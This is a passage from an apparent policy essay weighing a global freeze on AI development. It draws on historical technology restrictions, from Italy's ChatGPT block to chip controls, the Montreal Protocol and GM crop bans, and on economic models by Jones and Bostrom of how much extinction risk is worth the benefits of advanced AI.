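If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to support a later one, when it would help more. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could advance very rapidly when it ends. Holding both back, as MIRI proposes, would reduce that danger but increase the economic loss.

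A freeze could also be dangerous if it worked too well. Governments might build a strong control apparatus to enforce it and keep that apparatus for other purposes, or a short moratorium might become permanent. Bostrom sees the least risk of this when a leading company pauses alone, since its pause ends when a competitor catches up, but he thinks current leads are a few months at most. A global ban with strict inspection would stop work from moving elsewhere, but it would also leave nobody outside the ban to show what everyone else was missing.

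He is more favourable to a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors check that both countries' biggest data centres are idle. A short pause would forgo fewer benefits and leave less time for detection to become less effective. But it wouldn't give safety researchers the decades that Scher and colleagues think they may need.

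### Where the United States and China stand

Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Their plan starts with joint declarations, moves to secure communication between officials, and sets binding limits only later.

By autumn 2026 the United States and China had started on something like the early stages. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The dialogue doesn't limit anyone's training, but an incident channel could keep a false alarm from being mistaken for a violation.

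The American government was reluctant to restrict its own companies. On 29 September Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. That day he and six technology chiefs signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A government with this attitude is close to the top of the table of beliefs, where the added risk looks small and defecting becomes worthwhile early. It would probably leave a freeze soon after joining, if it joined at all.

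China's willingness is harder to judge. China gives up little by agreeing to talk, and because it is slightly behind, it might welcome a pause that stopped the leader. It might also fear that a freeze would lock it into second place.

### Pressure on a guardian superintelligence

If a guardian superintelligence worked, no state or company could break the freeze. The race would instead come earlier, over who built the guardian and chose its goals. A country that expected a rival to build one would have a strong reason to build its own first.

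After that, people could only press for changes to the guardian's mandate. Patients might argue that a banned medical model was no threat, or companies might ask for faster chips. If the guardian granted such requests, the same gradual widening of exemptions could follow, though a superintelligence might judge the requests better than a committee. If it refused, nobody could leave the freeze. The people in charge of a treaty have a reason to keep the freeze bearable, because members can withdraw. A guardian would have no such reason unless its builders had put one into its goals.

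Bostrom describes how a delay could become endless even if everyone wanted it to end eventually. Like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, people could decide to wait each time a launch date arrived. The same could happen if the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting, because each new generation would find its own reasons to delay. He writes that competition would probably prevent this among several countries, but that an endless delay is a greater concern with a single dominant actor.

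Goertzel's 200-year limit on his AI Nanny would help with this, provided the Nanny obeyed it. It would help less with the Nanny's legitimacy. Nearly everyone alive after the first century would have been born under a ruler they hadn't chosen and couldn't remove, and would be making sacrifices to avoid a danger they had never seen.

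## What have earlier bans and restrictions cost, and did they hold?

Governments have restricted technologies before, and researchers have measured some of the results, whereas theorists of defection have to assume most of their numbers. The closest cases to a freeze on AI come from computing.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access, so economists could compare them with Italian programmers.

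The often-cited 50% drop in output during Italy's ChatGPT block comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which followed about 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. The figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program, by programmers who listed an employer. About 2.4% of them published a release on a normal day. That share fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. The amount of code they submitted didn't clearly change.

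A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a larger study of 36,000 users. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output over the first four working days of the ban, though Italians closed about a third fewer issues (reports of bugs and requests for changes). Less experienced users became slightly more productive without ChatGPT, perhaps because the 2023 version often gave them faulty code and they couldn't spot the mistakes.

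Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT block to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT lowered their measure of productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Novices lost the most productivity, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. The longer window makes this a better estimate than one based on four days, since a software change can take weeks to design, write and test. However, Bonabi and colleagues counted actions such as submitting code, which is a weak measure of how useful the code was.

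A loss of 6.4% for four weeks is about 0.5% of a year's work. But *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the block than shares in less exposed firms. Four weeks of lost output can't explain a gap that large. Investors may have feared a lasting ban, or the exposed firms may have had other problems that month. In a later paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, the same team found more direct evidence of the block's effects. Italian financial analysts used less AI during the block and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms.

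Many Italians got around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured Google searches for virtual private networks, which let users appear to be in another country. On the first working day, the Italian search index was 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than they would have expected. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose about 9% that week. Programmers could also switch to GitHub Copilot, Claude or Google's Bard, which all stayed legal. The measured losses are therefore probably smaller than those an effective ban would cause.

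Italy's ChatGPT ban is a better guide to a regime that withdrew existing models than to MIRI's draft treaty, which would leave them in use. Even for such a regime it is only a rough guide, because programmers in 2026 rely on AI for much more of their work than they did in April 2023.

### What chip controls cost the sellers

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Economists know most about the cost of a related policy, under which American companies need a licence to supply foreign organisations listed by the Commerce Department. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) matched 732 listed Chinese companies, universities and institutes to their American suppliers, then compared those suppliers with American firms of similar size in the same industry.

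When the government listed a customer, the supplier's share price fell 2.5% more than expected. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the total loss was $130 billion. The suppliers' revenue, profits and employment also fell. They stopped selling to the listed customers and often dropped other Chinese customers too, probably for fear that those would pass the goods on to the listed ones. Over the next three years, they did not replace the lost customers with new ones, either at home or in friendly countries.

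A loss of $130 billion is under 1% of the $20 trillion fall in share prices in McCluskey's model, as one would expect from controls that covered only some customers of some companies. The finding that sellers of restricted technology couldn't easily find other buyers is more useful for assessing a freeze.

Nvidia's experience was easier, because it could sell nearly everything it made. Its sales of H200 chips to China brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that new American rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the rules would cost nothing because the backlog of orders was so long. Both claims appear in The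 Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Under a worldwide freeze, Nvidia would have no backlog of orders for better chips to make up for lost sales.

Supporters of the controls object to measuring their cost in lost sales. CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* argues for judging them by how American firms stand against foreign competitors, and says that helping China reach the frontier sooner would do those firms more damage in the end. A government could use that argument to defend its controls to shareholders, but not to defend a treaty that stops everyone at once, because such a treaty isn't meant to put anyone ahead.

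### How many chips got through

Researchers have to estimate the scale of chip smuggling from the cases that have come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total AI computing. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways and blended them:

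- It added up chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most of them came from two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. It then adjusted for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody noticed, which gave about 530,000.
- It multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each one sells, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. That gave about 700,000.

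The first method depends mostly on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true share were 10%, the total would be much higher. But other evidence also points to smuggling. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

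Smuggling on that scale would defeat a treaty like MIRI's. Working together at full speed, 660,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for a whole training run, in about 25 minutes. In practice, the smuggled chips have many owners, and no one could combine them all.

The comparison also understates, in one respect, how enforceable the treaty would be. Selling these chips inside China is legal, so American officials have to stop the trade without Chinese help. Under a treaty, Chinese inspectors would be looking for hidden chips too. But if the Chinese government itself wanted to cheat, the situation would be much more like today's.

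### Did the controls make China more efficient?

Companies that can't buy better chips have a reason to get more out of the ones they have. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections between chips to comply with the 2022 rules. According to the V3 technical report, DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication with other chips, which recovered some of the lost speed. They would have had little reason to do this with unrestricted chips.

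Chinese companies reacted similarly to older controls. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and bought more from countries outside the American rules. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, cites a study finding that controls between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations.

The effect on AI is easy to exaggerate. Training methods were improving quickly everywhere, and Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3's low cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. Efficiency also hasn't made up for the missing hardware. The Hudson Institute, a think tank that favours keeping America's lead, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. So the controls probably held China back, but they also gave its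 engineers a strong reason to work on the kind of algorithms that a treaty would need to ban.

### Four years of changing rules

The rule has changed repeatedly. The US government tightened it in October 2023 and again in April 2025, then loosened it that July. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. In January 2026 officials began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming they should refuse them.

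The US approved the sale of nearly 880,000 AI chips to Chinese firms, Business Today reported, though Alibaba got approval for only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it had requested. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Tencent got permission to buy 150,000, although the Pentagon had already listed it as a company linked to the Chinese military. In *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, The Information cited three people who said the head of the responsible bureau had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

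Then China was reluctant to take the chips. It wanted its companies to buy Chinese processors, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia stopped shipping them in November.

The same month, Washington tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had been renting controlled chips in other countries' data centres, which was generally legal. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule to stop this. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre giving a company with a Chinese parent access to more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. That threshold is nearly 50 times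 the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered.

Exemptions weakened the chip controls, and would probably weaken a freeze too. The government relaxed its own rule, which it considered vital to national security, when a large company asked. It also took four years to close the gap for rented computing, which any treaty would need to close on the first day.

### Encryption

American export controls on encryption failed almost completely. During the Cold War the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies needed a licence to export it. By the 1990s they could easily get permission only for weak versions, usually with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's browser in eight days, using idle time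 on his colleagues' computers.

The export controls on encryption were hard to enforce because software is only text. After Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP spread abroad in 1991, American prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. MIT Press published the program's code as a book, which people could legally send overseas. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries.

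In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute forecast that the controls would cost the American economy $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. Companies were lobbying against them at the time, and the government removed most of the controls in January 2000, before anyone could test the forecast.

The export rules were also still making people less safe 15 years after they ended. In 2015 security researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old, weak export keys, which programmers had never removed.

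A ban on algorithms would have the same weakness, because a better training method can also be shared as text. Chips are easier to control because they have to be manufactured and shipped.

### Scientists who stopped themselves

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying new genes might spread disease. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

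Paul Berg later recalled that scientists everywhere had observed the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. It lasted about seven months, few laboratories could do the experiments, and those that could would have had to publish to gain anything from cheating. Few people lost anything, since patients could use insulin from pigs and cows until American regulators approved human insulin, the most important early product, in 1982.

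The guidelines came under pressure once money was involved. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that officials hadn't yet certified. The team destroyed the results and started again. Genentech won the race to make human insulin in 1978, partly by building the gene chemically, which the guidelines didn't cover. Regulators relaxed the rules over the next few years as experiments continued without accidents.

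This is the most encouraging case for people who want AI researchers to stop voluntarily, but it was a pause of months among people who knew one another. The AI companies' own pauses in 2026 were similar in that respect.

### Modified crops

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow almost none. In a 2014 review of 147 studies, Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that adopting modified crops had raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68% on average, and had cut pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger in poor countries, so European farmers probably gave up smaller gains than these averages.

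Europe banned growing genetically modified crops much more thoroughly than using them. European consumers hardly noticed the ban, since farmers had good conventional seeds and kept importing modified soya to feed their animals.

The harm may have been far greater for poor people elsewhere. Golden Rice is genetically modified to produce a source of vitamin A, and a lack of that vitamin blinds and kills children. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of life to ten years of delay. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the social scientist Dominic Glover disputed that opposition explained the delay, arguing that breeders were still struggling to get good yields from the rice. If they were right, much of the delay would have happened anyway.

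Some farmers planted modified seeds illegally where they could profit from them. Brazil's courts blocked modified soya in 1998, but farmers in the south smuggled it in from Argentina. By 2003 it covered most of the soya land in Rio Grande do Sul, the southernmost state, and the government legalised the harvest because it couldn't realistically destroy it. In 2001, Indian officials found thousands of hectares of unapproved insect-resistant cotton in Gujarat, and they approved a version of the crop a few months later.

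Farmers who broke the ban kept the extra profit, and genetically modified plants look like ordinary ones. Small companies running unapproved AI on their own computers would have a similar incentive and be similarly hard to detect.

### Nuclear power

Construction of nuclear plants slowed sharply after the 1970s as costs rose and accidents turned voters against nuclear power, though few countries banned it outright. The lost benefit may be the largest of any case here. Peter Lang calculated in 2017 that if costs had kept falling as they did until the late 1960s, nuclear power could have replaced enough coal and gas by 2015 to prevent up to 9.5 million deaths, mostly from air pollution.

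This estimate generously assumes that costs would have fallen for almost 50 more years, though they also rose in France, where the government strongly supported nuclear power. Germany offers firmer evidence because it closed reactors that were already running. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha compared actual electricity production with what a statistical model predicted if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imports filled most of the gap, costing society €3 billion to €8 billion a year (about 0.1% to 0.2% of German GDP), mostly through deaths from dirtier air.

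Germany still closed its last three reactors in 2023. The electricity supply had stayed reliable, and nobody could tell which deaths the extra coal had caused. A policy can therefore be very expensive and still last for decades if the losses are spread across many people and nobody gets rich by breaking it. The German ban was also hard to break because nobody can run a power station in secret. The case supports the view that whether a freeze lasts depends less on its total losses than on what a defector could gain.

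### Two treaties

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined, and they have eliminated about 99% of the controlled substances. Chemical companies had substitutes within a few years. A 1997 study for Environment Canada estimated that the protocol would cost a total of $235 billion between 1987 and 2060 and prevent $459 billion in damage to fisheries, farming and materials, not counting the health benefits.

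Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. A second team traced much of the increase to eastern China, where some factories were still illegally using CFC-11 to make foam because it was cheaper. China cracked down, and emissions soon fell again. Scientists took about six years to notice the increase, even though CFC-11 spreads around the world and anyone with the right instrument can measure it. A hidden cluster of AI chips emits nothing that can be measured worldwide in this way.

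The protocol also shows that exemptions don't have to keep growing. After 2005 rich countries could use methyl bromide, a pesticide, only where farmers had no good alternative. The United States initially claimed exemptions for more than a third of its old consumption, mostly for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, then reduced them to almost nothing over about a decade as farmers found other methods. It's unclear what alternative would allow exemptions to shrink under an AI freeze.

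Among these cases, the worst breach was of the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons from 1975 but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union had helped write it, yet secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, much of it inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but couldn't prove anything until Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

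The Soviet Union gained little from its germ weapons, since it already had nuclear ones. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote after emigrating that he and his colleagues never believed the United States had given up its own programme, which it had done in 1969. That fits the concern that a state will cheat if it expects its rival to, even when it has little to gain.

### The cases side by side

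| Restriction | Forgone benefit | Substitute | How visible was cheating? | How long did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | About 6% of programmers' activity, on the best estimate | Yes, other AI tools | Barely, person by person | Four weeks |
| US chip controls on China | $130 billion in share value from related controls; less AI computing in China | Partly, through Chinese chips and better methods | Poor; about a quarter may come to light | Since 2022, with repeated changes |
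| US encryption controls | Disputed; industry forecast up to $96 billion over five years | Yes, foreign products | Very poor once code was public | Decades, until 2000 |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Small | Yes, animal insulin | Good, in a small field that published | About seven months |
| European limits on modified crops | Moderate in Europe, perhaps large in poor countries | Yes, other seeds and imports | Poor from farm to farm | Since 1998, partly loosened |
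| Slowing of nuclear power | Possibly millions of lives | Yes, but dirtier | Very good | Decades, with some reversals |
| Montreal Protocol | $235 billion over 73 years, less than the benefits | Yes, within a few years | Good, but it took about six years | Since 1989 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Small | Yes, nuclear weapons | Very poor | Since 1975, with a breach of about 17 years |

Nearly every restriction that people tolerated for long left them a substitute, even if it was a bad one. Under MIRI's draft, existing models would substitute for better ones. It is hard to say whether they would stay good enough, because people can see roughly what a better model would do for them, while Europeans never could see what the restricted seeds would do for them.

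### What the cases can't show

No government has frozen a technology as widely used as computing. CFCs had a handful of main uses, and the global cost of replacing them over 73 years was $235 billion. If a deep freeze lowered US growth by an estimated 0.3 percentage points a year, the country would lose about nine times as much as the CFC total in the twentieth year alone.

Most of the restrictions were also local, so the restricted activity continued elsewhere. Italians could use a foreign server, German utilities could buy foreign electricity, and European farmers could import American soya, which kept the costs down. Researchers could also compare restricted places with unrestricted ones, and they couldn't have measured much otherwise. A worldwide freeze would leave no France or Portugal to compare with, so no one could count the inventions it had prevented.

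The list is probably biased too, though it's hard to know in which direction. Historians and economists study restrictions that caused a scandal, a lawsuit or a smuggling trade. If a community quietly decided not to develop something and nobody tried, there may be no record. Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, collected some lesser-known examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) to counter the idea that people never hold back a valuable technology. One is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills around 500,000 people a year. After a small trial in the 1960s seemed to make some children ill, American regulators prohibited such vaccines in 1979. Hardly anyone outside the field heard of the rule, which stood until 2005, and the world still has no licensed vaccine.

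## Is the loss worth bearing, and for how long?

The regulators who prohibited the streptococcus vaccine weighed possible harm to some children against deaths from an infection. Governments considering a freeze on AI would face the same kind of choice with far larger numbers on both sides. They would give up income and medical progress, and in return might lower the chance that AI kills everyone. Economists and philosophers have compared the two in several ways, and their answers depend mostly on how much extra wealth improves a life, whether superintelligence would also lengthen lives, and whose lives count.

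### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it until:

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

The right side is 10. Jones puts the left side at about 6 for the average American, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year. The left side rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and another dollar matters less to them. So they should use the AI until the left side reaches 10, then switch it off.

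How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's figures, the average American is already six-sevenths of the way to that ceiling, so even infinite wealth would make her life only a sixth better.

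With a gamma of 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, which carries a one in three chance of extinction and makes them 55 times richer if they survive. With a gamma of 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side of the equation falls to 5, and they should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the main lesson is how sharply the answer changes with them.

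His other model is closer to the choice between building AGI and permanently blocking it. In it, AI poses a one-time risk of extinction at the start, and if people survive, they get its benefits forever. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the extinction risk above which blocking AI is better.

| Gamma | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite wealth at once | Growth of 10%, and the death rate halves |
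|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones finds a gamma of 1 or less unappealing because it would justify almost any gamble for infinite wealth. Much of the economics literature uses higher values, at which growth alone is a weak reason to accept a serious chance of extinction. Even the explosive growth that makes up most of the high estimates of a freeze's cost would justify only a few percent risk of extinction.

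Longer lives change the answer far more than greater wealth does. In Jones's model, people discount the future by 1% a year and also face a 1% yearly chance of dying, so they value each year 2% less than the one before. If AI halves the death rate, that figure falls to 1.5%, and the future becomes worth a third more. Taking a one in four chance of losing that future would then roughly break even, before counting any growth. The case against a freeze therefore depends much more on medicine than on income, although how much AI would speed up medicine is also in doubt.

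Caring more about the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces death rates. When Jones lowered the discount rate, with a gamma of 2 and infinite wealth, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI left death rates unchanged. If AI halved them, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%, because all the later generations would live longer too. Jones notes that both models are limited because they treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people would disagree.

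### What one percentage point is worth

American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies that figure to AI. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per person, which is roughly $85,000. Jones also notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed about 0.3% of people.

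His rule for the best level of spending on safety is:

share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is about 180 years of consumption. With a cautious effectiveness of 0.01 and a 1% risk of extinction, the right side is 1.8%. Jones's full model, in which spending is more effective, gives 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

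Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. According to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing the risk.

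Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. A government could use the same value of life to judge whether to block AGI. At $10 million, a life is worth about 118 years of GDP per head, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about 1.2 years of GDP. In Sytsma's RAND model, blocking AGI until 2045 cost 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP, so a block would have to cut the risk by 1.0 to 2.4 points to justify its cost. If the gap in growth continues after 2045, the cost is up to 7.7 times GDP, and the block would have to cut the risk by up to about 6.5 points.

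Those thresholds are surprisingly low, given that a typical Agent World economy ends up 65% larger. But Sytsma's model leaves out longer lives, which Jones's work suggests matter most. The $10 million figure also comes from choices about small risks to one person at a time, and nobody knows whether it can be scaled up to risks that affect everyone at once.

### Why one paper accepts almost no risk

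Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how likely extinction would have to be before a planner acting for humanity refused to build AI that can do all human work. They compare steady growth of 1.75% a year without such AI to much faster growth if it is built and people survive.

If AI raises growth to 20% and people discount the future by 1% a year, a planner would accept a 59% chance of immediate extinction with a gamma of 1, but only about a 1 in 150,000 chance with a gamma of 2. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the planner would often prefer not to build the AI if the risk can't be cut to zero.

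The second figure is far lower than Jones's 5% to 7%, mostly because of the starting consumption in its model. In that model, life has no value at the minimum consumption needed to survive. The published results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum, so people begin almost at the ceiling of well-being and have almost nothing to gain. This starting point also makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, while Jones uses six. Nobody values life that highly in practice, so Jones's numbers are the better guide.

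A weaker form of Growiec and Prettner's conclusion still holds. With a gamma of 2 and Jones's assumptions, a 10% risk is still not worth taking for growth alone. They add that a few leaders of AI companies may decide for everyone, and that these leaders' success in business suggests they are less afraid of risk than most people.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom reaches a very different result in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by counting years of life. He considers only people alive now and compares them to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die immediately in an operation but will eventually die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

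His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. The gamble lengthens the average life if:

(1 − chance of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any chance of extinction below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. The 97% figure assumes that the only alternative is a permanent ban, and Bostrom doesn't present the figure as a policy.

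Waiting is the more realistic alternative, because safety researchers could use the time. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year while people keep dying of ordinary causes. The best waiting time is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of extinction today and *r* is how fast it falls. The yearly death rates before and after superintelligence are *m*₀ (1/40) and *m*₁ (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch immediately. It gives these waiting times:

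| Risk of extinction today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | None | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only if the risk from AGI is high and falls at a moderate rate. If it falls very fast, researchers soon finish most of the work of reducing it. If it hardly falls, the main effect of waiting is lost lives.

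Under the formula, if the risk falls 10% a year, waiting should end when it reaches about 19%. One reason this threshold is so high is that the formula assumes 2.5% of people die each year, while the real figure is about 0.75%. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average of 40 more years of life, but real deaths come mostly in old age. Bostrom's basic model therefore overstates the lives lost in a short delay by a factor of about three. With the real rate, waiting should continue until the risk is about 6%. Starting from 50%, that would take about 20 years instead of 9. The best wait is probably between these, since the people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged.

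In Bostrom's analysis, discounting the future makes waiting more attractive, because centuries of extra life then count for less, while a much better quality of life after superintelligence makes waiting less attractive. Of the complications he adds, letting safety progress vary over time changes the results most. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have a system capable of AGI to study, with very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and slower progress after that. The best plan is then often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

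Bostrom's plan is nearly the opposite of MIRI's draft treaty, which would stop developers long before AGI and hold them there. It depends on someone being able to pause once a dangerous system already exists. If an AI can't be contained long enough to study, as MIRI fears, the most productive time for safety research never comes.

One of Bostrom's complications favours a longer freeze. If new treatments cut deaths from ageing by 90% within five years, no more people would die of ageing during a 50-year wait than in ten years at today's rates. Narrow medical AI, which most of the proposed regimes would allow, could make a long freeze much more bearable. He doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are without AGI.

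### A rough break-even

One can work out the same trade-off without Bostrom's model. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If superintelligence would prevent every one of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to as many expected deaths as a 0.75% risk of extinction. So a year's delay saves lives on average if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

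The break-even limits how long a freeze can be justified. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who accepts the 10% estimate couldn't justify more than about 13 years of delay on this basis, even if the delay removed all the risk. At 5%, the limit is under seven years. Justifying a freeze of several decades requires a much higher estimate of the danger or a different view of whose lives count.

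The 0.75 figure is too high in two ways. Superintelligence wouldn't prevent every death in its first year, since new treatments have to be tested, manufactured and delivered. If it prevented a third of them, the break-even would fall to 0.25 points. It would also save lives only if the launch went well, so a 50% chance of extinction would halve the expected loss from waiting.

The figure is too low in other ways. It leaves out the pain, poverty and slower growth that people who survive the delay would experience, and any disaster, such as a pandemic, that superintelligence might have prevented. It also rests on the assumption that a year of delay makes AI safer. A badly designed freeze might not, for example if it drove the work into secret projects or if the ban on algorithm research also stopped useful safety work.

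The largest omission by far is people not yet born. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom himself argued that someone who counts all possible future people equally should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If only people now alive count, the break-even delay is about 16 months.

### Whose lives count, and who decides?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects strongly to Bostrom leaving out future people. He was surprised that Bostrom, whose earlier work emphasised the far future, had put off that analysis for a later paper. Bostrom says he is examining one moral view among several, but Häggström thinks this lets him disown a reckless conclusion while still putting it in front of policymakers.

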